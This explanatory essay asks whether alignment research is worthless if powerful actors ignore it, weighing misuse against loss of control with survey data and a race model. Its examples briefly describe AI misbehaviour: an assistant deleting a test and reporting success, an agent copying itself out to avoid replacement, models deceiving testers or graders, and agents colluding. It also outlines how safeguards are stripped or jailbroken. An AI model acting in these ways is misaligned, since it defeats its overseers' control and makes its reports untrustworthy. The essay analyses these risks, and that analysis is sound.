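# Is AI alignment research worthless if powerful actors ignore it?

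## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI alignment research is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is the largest part of technical safety research, the broader search for ways to make AI systems themselves safer. People new to this work often ask how a successful method would help if the people who matter did not use it. A government rushing to beat a rival can skip the precautions, a criminal can remove them, and a company can decide that they cost too much.

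Politicians reason in a similar way about slowing AI down. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both arguments treat one party's care as futile because another party is careless. But Bessent was talking about a pause, not about research. A country that pauses loses ground for as long as its rival carries on, whereas it can keep building while it pays for alignment research. If it publishes the results, the rival can use them too.

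### The argument and the reply

In numbered steps, the case against the research is short:

1. Many actors will build or obtain capable AI.
2. Some of them will not apply safety methods.
3. One such actor is enough for a catastrophe.
4. So research on safety methods changes little.

The usual reply has the same length:

1. For years to come, only a few organisations will be able to train the most capable models.
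2. Those few have reasons of their own to want control of their systems.
3. Wanting control does not give them control; they have to know how to get it.
4. So it matters whether they know how.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Someone who gives the reply can grant that many people will ignore safety methods, and even that a single careless actor with one of the best models might be enough to cause a disaster. They deny that the careless actors have the best models now. If everyone else catches up within months, the reply will hold only for those months.

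The original argument depends mainly on the claim that one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) made a similar claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagined a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. It would hardly matter in such a world that nearly everybody is decent, because a few people among billions would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves (Bostrom calls them "the apocalyptic residual"), and no present-day police force can watch everyone closely enough to stop them all. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. That is a reasonable threshold for "catastrophe" in this dispute too.

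Bostrom adds that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to cause and still endanger civilisation. A weapon that kills a thousand people could devastate civilisation only if a great many people could get it, but one that kills a billion could do so even if it were quite hard to make.

The same thought experiment also suggests a reply. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, and partly because of treaties, only nine states have the bomb, and nobody believes that a group outside government has ever had one. The question for AI is whether a dangerous system is closer to the imagined bomb, which can be made with glass and a battery, or to the real one, which needs material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology as dangerous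 and easy to make as the imagined bomb remains to be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

The reply also has a weakness, in its second step. Developers have reasons to want control over their systems. A company whose software agent wipes a customer's database will lose the customer, and no general wants a weapon that picks its own targets. But these reasons don't show that developers will give up whatever control requires. Every safety method has a safety cost, meaning the money, time or performance that a developer gives up by using it. A developer may accept enough of this cost to sell a product, but much less than a more dangerous system would need.

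### What the words mean

"Alignment" has a narrow and a wide sense, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. In the narrow sense, an aligned system does what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, an aligned assistant repairs the fault in the program, while a misaligned one deletes the test and reports success. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses the wide sense. It defines alignment as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. The narrow sense makes the present dispute intelligible, because a system aligned in that sense will also obey a fraudster unless its developer intended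 otherwise and succeeded in building the system to act on that intention.

Misuse and loss of control need separate names. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system that does what they ask. For example, a swindler might have a chatbot write a thousand convincing letters that claim to come from a thousand different banks. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its developers' and users' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. For example, an AI agent that runs a company's servers might learn that the engineers plan to replace it, then copy itself to outside machines faster than they can find the copies. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control slightly differently, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They have a separate entry, "passive loss of control", for a society that relies on AI so heavily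 that human control declines. Alignment research chiefly aims to prevent the active kind.

*Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an answer written for newcomers, uses fire to explain the difference between misuse and accidental harm. People can burn down a village on purpose, but a fire lit with good intentions can also spread and burn down a city. The answer concludes that advanced AI will go well only if people both stop bad actors from misusing it and learn to build systems that are safe to use at all. Strictly speaking, alignment research addresses only the second task.

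Much of the first task falls to governance, meaning the laws, agreements, company rules and institutions that determine who builds and uses AI, and how. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* gives as examples the European Union's AI Act, the Biden administration's rules for the use of AI by US federal agencies, a unanimous United Nations General Assembly resolution, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded. A company's rule that its models must pass certain tests before going on sale is also governance.

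A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. For example, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Axios reported that the model was unreleased and more powerful than the company's Astra.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The training text is divided into tokens, which are fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. The reply depends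 on this quantity because large-scale calculation needs chips, electricity and money, and anyone who lacks them cannot train a frontier model, however clever or malicious they are.

Outsiders can do more with a finished model if they have its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Once people have copied the parameters, the developer cannot recall them. A closed model stays with its developer. ChatGPT users, for example, send text to OpenAI and get text back without ever holding the model, so the company can watch for abuse and shut accounts.

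Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm: refusals learned in training, monitoring of user requests, and bans on users who make harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a safeguard differs from alignment in the narrow sense because it makes the model disobey a particular user on the developer's instructions.

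### Who can bypass safety work, and how

The argument concerns four kinds of powerful or ill-intentioned actors: states, corporations, criminals, and lone hackers. States include their armies and intelligence services. Corporations include the few that train frontier models and the many that build products on them. Criminals mostly want money. Lone hackers have skill but little equipment, and their motives range from curiosity to the destructive ones that worry Bostrom. Calling all of them "bad actors who will ignore alignment" hides how much their capabilities differ.

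The simplest form of bypass is to train a model without applying the safety methods, perhaps to save three months. This requires training a model, so at the frontier only corporations can do it, along with states that run or commission their own projects. Corporations can do it most easily because they already have the staff and machines. A criminal gang can also train a model without any safety work, but only a small one with limited capabilities.

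Removing the methods means undoing alignment work that the developer has done. With an open-weight model, this takes few resources. The user trains the model a little further on examples in which it complies with requests it used to refuse. Criminals and lone hackers can do this, and it is their main option. States can do it too, and they are the best placed to steal a closed model's parameters and retrain it the same way. A jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards, is similar to removal but weaker. It works on closed models, but it leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can notice it and close the gap.

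Overruling requires authority rather than chips or parameters, so a lone hacker cannot do it. A chief executive might release a new model because a competitor is about to launch, even though the safety team found that the model deceives its testers. A defence ministry might tell its supplier to remove a refusal that gets in the way of an operation. Executives can overrule safety staff inside their own firm. States are the most able of the four to overrule, because they can do it to every firm under their jurisdiction through law, contracts or pressure.

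These forms of bypass differ in what they discard. A developer who never does the alignment work risks losing control of a system that may not obey. A criminal who strips the refusals from a downloaded model discards the safeguards but keeps the alignment, since he wants the model to obey and for the most part it still does. The complaint that powerful people will ignore alignment research is therefore nearly the opposite of the complaint that they will use obedient AI for harm. In the first case the research goes unused, and in the second the wrong people benefit from it. Better alignment methods might answer the first complaint if they became cheap enough, but they do nothing about the second problem and could make it worse.

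### Worthless or insufficient

A reader may accept the first three steps of the argument and still reject the fourth. Hardly anyone needs to dispute that alignment research is insufficient, meaning that catastrophe remains possible even after the research succeeds. Calling it worthless is a stronger claim, which is that the chance of catastrophe is the same with the research as without it.

Research can reduce the risk of catastrophe without solving the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten actors each have a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of causing one. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 65 per cent. Now suppose research removes the danger from five of the systems, while the other five actors ignore it. The chance of catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about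 41 per cent. That is still far too high to call the problem solved, but it is 24 percentage points lower than it would be without the research.

If the risk from each actor is instead nine in ten, catastrophe is all but certain with ten careless actors and still 99.999 per cent likely with five. In that case the research is next to worthless. "One such actor is enough" can therefore mean either that one careless actor *could* cause a catastrophe or that one of them almost certainly *will*. Only the second, stronger claim supports the conclusion. The example is crude, because real actors are not equally dangerous, and they copy one another, so their risks are not independent. Winning over the few actors with the best models does far more than their number suggests if most of the danger lies with them, but less if it lies with actors who will never listen.

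For the research to be worthless, at least one of two things would have to be true. The first is that the developers of frontier models gain nothing from it, either because they disregard the results or because their systems would have stayed under control anyway. The second is that somebody else causes a catastrophe almost regardless of what those developers do. In both cases, the benefits must also fail to spread. A cheaper method must not persuade any developer who would otherwise have skipped it, and careful developers' safe systems must be of no real use in defending everyone else against unsafe ones. Together, these conditions require much more than some people ignoring safety advice.

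Some critics go further and argue that the research may do harm. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an essay whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, describes one way this could happen. Cautious companies adopt more safety methods than reckless ones, which slows them down. Because companies with better AI improve it faster, the reckless companies pull ahead, and they are more likely to get everyone killed. The essay expects this uneven adoption if the safety movement lacks a strong branch for advocacy and policy. It also assumes that only a handful of companies are at the frontier. It agrees with the reply on that point but disagrees about what those companies will do with the research.

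## Why solving alignment might not prevent catastrophe

People who put governance first think catastrophe could still happen even if alignment research succeeded and any developer who wanted an AI system that follows its developer's intentions could have one. Some of them also think the research makes catastrophe more likely. It is much harder to show that the research does harm than that alignment is insufficient, but writers who have shown only that alignment is insufficient sometimes proceed as if they had shown both.

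### Who gives the orders

Whether a technical advance makes the world safer depends partly on who uses it. A model that does what its user wants will write code for someone rushing to build a dangerous AI system, and a truthful model will answer that person's questions. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, helps engineers find out why their model fails, so they can build a stronger one. Companies adopt such results almost immediately, because customers pay for a model that does what they want and the company's own programmers work faster with it.

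Some researchers with long experience of AI risk conclude that no area of technical research, including alignment, is helpful in itself. They want their colleagues to think about how companies and governments will use a result before assuming that it helps. They don't think all such work is bad, or even that speeding up AI always is, because if chips accumulate for years before anyone learns to use them well, a system that arrives late could become very powerful very suddenly.

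*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes the more radical argument that "it is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." Nielsen assumes that developers have built artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. In one example, a member of a doomsday cult asks such a system for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccines. A well-behaved consumer product refuses, but armies and some open-source developers will set different limits on what their systems may reveal, and the cultist needs only one system that answers. Nielsen calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin", and expects superintelligence to find such recipes quickly if they exist, whoever controls it.

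This is Bostrom's vulnerable world with a harsher assumption, since Bostrom's version does not require the technology to be cheap or easy. In both versions, the main uncertainty is whether any such recipes exist. Nielsen says he argued about this at length with a respected acquaintance who thinks their existence extremely unlikely, and that neither of them could prove anything.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society has other defences. Governments can control the equipment that makes DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and send the police after cults, and they will have superintelligent help with all of it. He answers that this works when threats arrive slowly. People have had millennia to build defences against fire, a free means of destruction, yet the United States still spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fire. A new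 threat a few orders of magnitude worse might leave no time to build comparable defences. Developers could also align their systems to refuse to work on technologies that institutions cannot yet handle. That might prevent the discovery of a recipe for ruin, as long as everyone with a sufficiently capable system wants the same restriction.

Obedient AI could do great harm without any such recipe, by making its owner too powerful. The first government or company to have it might design better weapons than anyone else, outcompete every other economy and then ignore its regulators. Rulers today depend on other people's work and consent, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and workers can strike. If machines do the work, rulers no longer need that cooperation. Countries that live off oil or minerals often have bad institutions for a similar reason, because the state's income doesn't come from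 its citizens' labour. People usually suggest a basic income for everyone as the remedy, but that doesn't explain why the owners of the machines would keep paying it, or who would pay people in countries without AI companies. Alignment in the narrow sense doesn't address these problems. But most of these scenarios fall well short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation unless they end in war or mass starvation.

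Competition might even stop developers from using an alignment method they already have. A developer close to building a dangerous system has every reason to use a method that keeps the system from killing its makers, but only if it believes in the danger. The method's drawbacks also have to be smaller than the loss the developer expects from falling behind in the race. Researchers use models of racing to try to work out when that is the case.

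### Methods that make misuse easier

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many of the techniques for preventing a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) from disempowering humanity probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. The paper defines AGI as systems superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. It takes the danger of misalignment seriously, but starts from the observation that a dictator cannot carry out a ten-year plan with an AI system that ignores half of his orders.

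They deny that the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". An aligned system follows the goals of some group. If that group is a company's board, everyone else is exposed to whatever the board wants, but if it includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside it to suffer. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to serve a tyrant. The trade-off arises in practice because once a technique for steering AI exists, people with quite different goals can use it to steer the same system toward those goals.

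The risk differs from one technique to another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the main model to score well with the second. A variant called constitutional AI replaces the human judges with a language model that applies written principles. Companies use these methods to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to people who want to cause harm. Training for harmlessness works against such people, but anyone who can train the model further can cheaply undo it and keep the model helpful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the inventors of constitutional AI warned that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

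*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a real example. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. When a tester of the early version played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, and gave names and reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but the example shows what helpfulness training produces by itself, and that more training towards what the developer wanted made the model less dangerous.

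In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of a model's internal activity that goes with, say, honesty or power-seeking, and then strengthen it or insert its opposite. The method works equally well for making a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so for now only developers and people who have stolen or downloaded the parameters can use it. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when given strange or hostile inputs. It makes jailbreaks harder, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct route from it to a misuse catastrophe. However, a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to correct.

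A similar tension affects how closely a system's goals should follow its owner's as they change. If the system's goals match the owner's today but then stay fixed, the owner cannot easily turn it to new crimes, but it will eventually work against the people it was built for. Updating its goals to follow the owner's removes that danger but lets the owner use it for anything. Many safety researchers want systems that accept correction from outside, but a system that accepts any correction will also accept it from someone who steals the system.

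Guest and colleagues call the general difficulty the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. If the principal is a totalitarian government, better alignment makes the system more useful for mass surveillance and the government less afraid that the system will go wrong. If the principal is a company and one of its customers has bad intentions, better alignment with the company makes misuse less likely, because the company wants its system to refuse. Whether alignment increases misuse therefore depends on who the principal is. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping powerful systems away from malicious principals through controls on large computing clusters, better protection against theft, and limits on publishing the parameters of the most powerful models.

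Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative". They extrapolate from the language models of 2025 and earlier to systems that did not exist, and they compare only a few techniques. If they are right, it matters a lot which alignment methods researchers work on and who gets them. That is a reason to choose alignment research carefully but only a weak reason to stop it, since misaligned AGI is the other danger in their dilemma. They see more promise in governance. Independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and a slower race would probably reduce both dangers, or at least would not reduce one by increasing the other.

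### How partial success can backfire

Guest and colleagues, writing for governments and foundations that might fund alignment research, warn of several other side effects. The least obvious arises when a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but is still too dangerous for everybody else.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a system, but if the system caused a disaster, the developer would lose $50 billion and society would lose $5 trillion. Release is profitable for the developer whenever the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent. If the system is worth $50 billion to society, release is good for society only when that chance is below 1 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the developer doesn't release the system, and it does no harm. If alignment work lowers the risk to 10 per cent, the developer releases it, and society takes on an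 expected loss of $500 billion for a benefit of $50 billion. If further work lowered the risk to half a per cent, release would benefit both the developer and society.

Guest and colleagues call the range in the middle a "dangerous valley". They suggest that governments license risky systems, so that a regulator can block a release that suits only the developer. The idea of the valley also assumes that the developer judges the risk correctly, which it may not. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was trained to pick things up but instead learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the people grading it thought it had succeeded. Success with today's systems can also create false confidence about later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft did not use RLHF to tame its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. The chatbot's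 odd behaviour did little damage and made many people aware of the problem.

Alignment research may also speed up AI development. RLHF made chatbots polite enough to sell, and Nielsen thinks it played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT and so in the race that followed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" in response. Nielsen concludes that alignment is "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay for anyway because it sells. He therefore thinks people who want to reduce the danger should do what the market won't pay for, such as improving governance or building up society's defences. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere.

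Companies pay for alignment that pleases customers. They have much less reason to pay for work that only makes a rare disaster less likely. Guest and colleagues give several reasons: competitors may skip such work, it is harder to measure than benchmark performance, and most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. They think the market is likely to neglect work such as methods for noticing when a system starts behaving in a new way, and experiments in which researchers deliberately build small misaligned models to see how the fault arises. Nielsen's argument is a reason for researchers to avoid work that companies would do without them. If Guest and colleagues are right, some alignment research is not work of that kind.

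A more basic problem with using the argument to show that alignment is worthless is that it concerns only what one more researcher adds. An extra person may add very little to work that companies would fund anyway, even if that work is essential. Nielsen agrees that it is essential, writing in a footnote that "to achieve the goal of safe ASI we need aligned ASIs". He objects to people mistaking this part of the job for the whole. Guest and colleagues, after listing what might go wrong, still call alignment efforts "extremely valuable".

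### Harm from systems that each behave well

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) uses "alignment" in its wide sense, which includes human values. Its most distinctive claim is that aligned parts do not necessarily make an aligned whole.

One of its examples is predictive policing, in which software decides where to send patrols. Police record more crime where they patrol more. The software learns from these records and sends still more patrols to the same districts, which leads to still more records. This feedback loop can run out of control even if the police record crime with perfect accuracy wherever they go and each decision looks reasonable given the data.

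Groups of AI agents can go wrong in other ways. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment that compared single agents with multi-agent organisations, all built from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but did worse by the ethical standards in those principles. In another experiment, agents with a shared cooperative goal could talk privately. Although nobody told them to collude, some ended up pursuing conflicting goals, and the group did worse. A simulation of opinions found that a tendency to conform could move a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each one started with.

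Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned. If they were slightly faulty, the group's bad behavior may simply come from the faults of its members. None of the experiments came close to a catastrophe, either. But they make it hard to believe that a developer can test one copy of a model, find it well behaved, and infer that a million interacting copies will be fine.

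The claim that alignment is not solvable rests partly on mathematical proofs that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently complex system, whether the system will always behave as specified. Such proofs concern the worst case. Engineers can prove particular programs correct even though no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. Großmann accepts that the results leave room for success with restricted systems, but doubts that approximate success is enough. A system that does something harmful once in a million uses will do so a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Whether this adds up to a catastrophe depends on whether the failures are small and separate or whether one of them can spread. Großmann recommends that societies invest now in institutions that can absorb such failures, and says explicitly that alignment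 research still has value.

### If alignment stays unsolved

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is misleading to treat AI safety as a problem that can be solved. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved nuclear "alignment", since reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities on command, but the world is still in danger because of what the owners might want. In his view, aligned AI would be enough for safety only if interactions between many systems could not cause a catastrophe and everyone in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects AI to spread as other powerful technologies have, and thinks some of its developers will then almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He therefore sees safety as continuous work, like maintaining a democracy, and would put the effort into making governments more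 competent, AI companies more transparent, and societies better prepared for disasters.

Judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of their day.

In a long debate with Casper, Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, said that hardly anyone in the field believes technical success would be sufficient. But without it, he argues, the world ends up with a recipe for making ever more powerful AI systems that don't care whether humans live or die. More and more people will get the recipe, and following it will be very profitable until the systems turn on their owners. Governance would then have to stop anyone from ever using it. Byrnes compares alignment research to inventing BSL-4, the strictest class of biological laboratory. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses with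 much weaker precautions, but nobody concludes from this that inventing BSL-4 was a waste of time. Some people should make the precautions cheap and easy to use, while others press laboratories to adopt them and others argue that certain experiments should not happen at all.

Casper and Byrnes mainly disagree about how close alignment is to being solved. Casper agrees that strict laboratories are good to have, and says he is criticizing how much attention alignment gets, particularly at the leading companies. But earlier in the exchange he had said that we are more likely than not *already* good enough at alignment for the purposes of safety. Byrnes thinks alignment is unsolved and will get much harder as systems change. If Casper is right, there is little alignment research left to do, and his priorities follow. If Byrnes is right, the argument from best practices fails, because people could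 follow the best practices available and still build something they cannot control. The nuclear comparison doesn't help decide between them, since it starts from a technology whose technical problem is already mostly solved.

The argument that the value of every advance depends on who receives it also depends on whether loss of control is more likely than a catastrophe caused by people with obedient AI. Someone who thinks loss of control is far more likely can see better methods for making AI obey as good on balance, even if they speed up development and sometimes serve the wrong people, while someone with the opposite expectation can reasonably see the same methods as a danger. Byrnes argued to Nielsen that if a single superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, everything depends on what it is trying to do. Nielsen replied that alignment is still only part of the job and that the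 market supplies plenty of it. He also granted that the effects are complicated, because he thinks alignment work has probably brought the arrival of such a system closer while making it less likely that there will be one at all.

### What surveyed experts expect

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The most direct comparison of its likelihood with that of misuse comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming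 that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

| Risk | No new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The first row of the table is misuse, and the last is close to loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design that could do harm through either, so it doesn't support one side over the other. The experts gave misuse a slightly higher figure, but the difference is too small to mean much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which includes the figure for misaligned AI. Participants also rated only the risks on which they had expertise, so the two figures come partly from different people.

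In this survey, a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than Bostrom's. The experts estimated that the measures they imagined would cut the misalignment risk by nearly half and the weapons risk by just over 40%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures vague, so one expert may have been thinking of better alignment methods and another of laws.

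The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. They mentioned deliberate weaponisation by humans less often, about as often as transport accidents. Infrastructure errors are accidents, though few of them would involve a system that nobody could stop. Most cyberattacks are misuse, so the ranking doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

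The same experts were much less worried about disasters near Bostrom's scale. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert put the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute did not divide these figures between misuse and loss of control.

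Neither survey supports a plan that addresses only one of the two dangers. An expert who thinks both dangers are about equally likely has reason to want both alignment research and governance. Simple arithmetic shows how the value of each depends on the other.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that four careful developers each run a risk *m* of losing control of a system and causing a catastrophe. Everyone who bypasses safety methods, together with everyone who misuses AI, adds a further risk *b*. If all these risks are independent, the chance that the world avoids catastrophe is

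(1 − *m*)⁴ × (1 − *b*).

If *m* is 5 per cent, the chance that all four developers keep control is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent. If alignment research halves *m* to 2.5 per cent but doesn't change *b*, that chance rises to 0.975⁴, or 90.4 per cent. How much this helps the world depends on *b*.

| Risk *b* from everyone else | Survival without research | Survival with research | Gain in percentage points |
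|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5% | 90.4% | 8.9 |
| 10% | 73.3% | 81.3% | 8.0 |
| 50% | 40.7% | 45.2% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Reckless and malicious people make alignment research less valuable, but it would be worthless only if they were certain to cause a catastrophe. Even if the risk of that were 50 per cent, the research would keep half the value it would have without such people.

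Suppose that laws and treaties reduce *b* from 50 to 10 per cent. The chance of survival then rises from 40.7 to 73.3 per cent without alignment research, a gain of 32.6 points, and from 45.2 to 81.3 per cent with it, a gain of 36.1 points. The same laws raise the value of the research from 4.5 points to 8.0. Governance and research each make the other more valuable because the world has to survive both dangers. Governance does more good than research in this example because *b* starts so high. If *b* started at 10 per cent and governance could only halve it, governance alone would add 4.1 points, about half of what the research adds.

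All of this assumes that research doesn't change *b*, but the critics' best arguments are that it does. Better alignment might raise *b* by giving tyrants more obedient tools or by speeding the spread of powerful AI. It might also lower *b* if safe methods became cheap enough that some developers stopped skipping them, or if careful developers' systems helped defend everyone else. If *b* starts at 50 per cent and the research lowers it to 45, the total gain doubles from 4.5 points to 9.0. If the research instead raises *b* to 60, survival falls to 36.1 per cent, 4.6 points lower than with no research. The research breaks even if *b* rises to about 55 per cent. If *b* starts at 10 per cent, the break-even point is nearly 19 per cent.

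## Competition and the use companies make of safety research

The calculation of survival chances assumed that four careful developers would use whatever methods alignment research produced. A developer in a race may skip some of them to avoid falling behind a rival. But some alignment methods also improve the product, and even a company in a hurry has good reason to use those. Whether a method gets used therefore depends a good deal on how much it helps or hinders a developer in the race.

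### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of such a race, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as planned with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

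A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. If *μ* is 2, the strongest possible team is two points ahead of the weakest, which cannot catch up even by dropping every precaution. If *μ* is 0.5, any team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

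Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.02, its chance of winning rises by 0.02/*μ*, or one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds 0.02 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.01. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 1, where both teams take every precaution and there is no risk. If *μ* were 1, the same cut would raise the team's chance of winning by two percentage points, and the balance would come at *s* = 0.5, a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

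If each team now learns its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team knows that it will probably win without gambling. With these values of *e* and *μ*, each team in equilibrium sets its safety at half its capability. If A has a capability of 1.6 and B has 1.5, A chooses a safety of 0.8 and B chooses 0.75. A wins by 0.8 to 0.75, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the same two teams are in far more danger. B thinks A's success is no better than a disaster, so it will give up all its precautions for any chance of winning, and doing so would bring its score to 1.5. A can keep B from winning only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster to 90 per cent. If B's capability were 1.0 instead, A could keep its safety at 0.6.

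Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

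Hostility makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that has no need to take risks. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race becomes more dangerous when rivals know more about each other's strength. This has not held up as a general rule. In a later model of races between states, rivals who can see each other's strength sometimes discover that one is far ahead, and then they compete less. In that model, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead made victory very likely.

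The model assumes that every team can choose complete safety (*s* = 1). This assumption is easy to miss, but it is the most important one for the dispute about alignment research, because it means researchers have already worked out how to build a safe system. The only question left is which teams will make the sacrifices needed to build one. The model therefore represents bypass well, but it cannot show that the research was pointless. If nobody knew how to make the system safe, even the most careful team could not choose complete safety.

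Armstrong and colleagues don't consider research that reduces the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions, but their formulas apply to it. If complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the race is mathematically equivalent to the original with *μ* doubled. The risk then falls from 33 to 8 per cent for two hostile teams that each know only their own capability, and from 42 to 23 per cent if all capabilities are public. The teams take more precautions because they gain less by skipping them, not because they have become more responsible.

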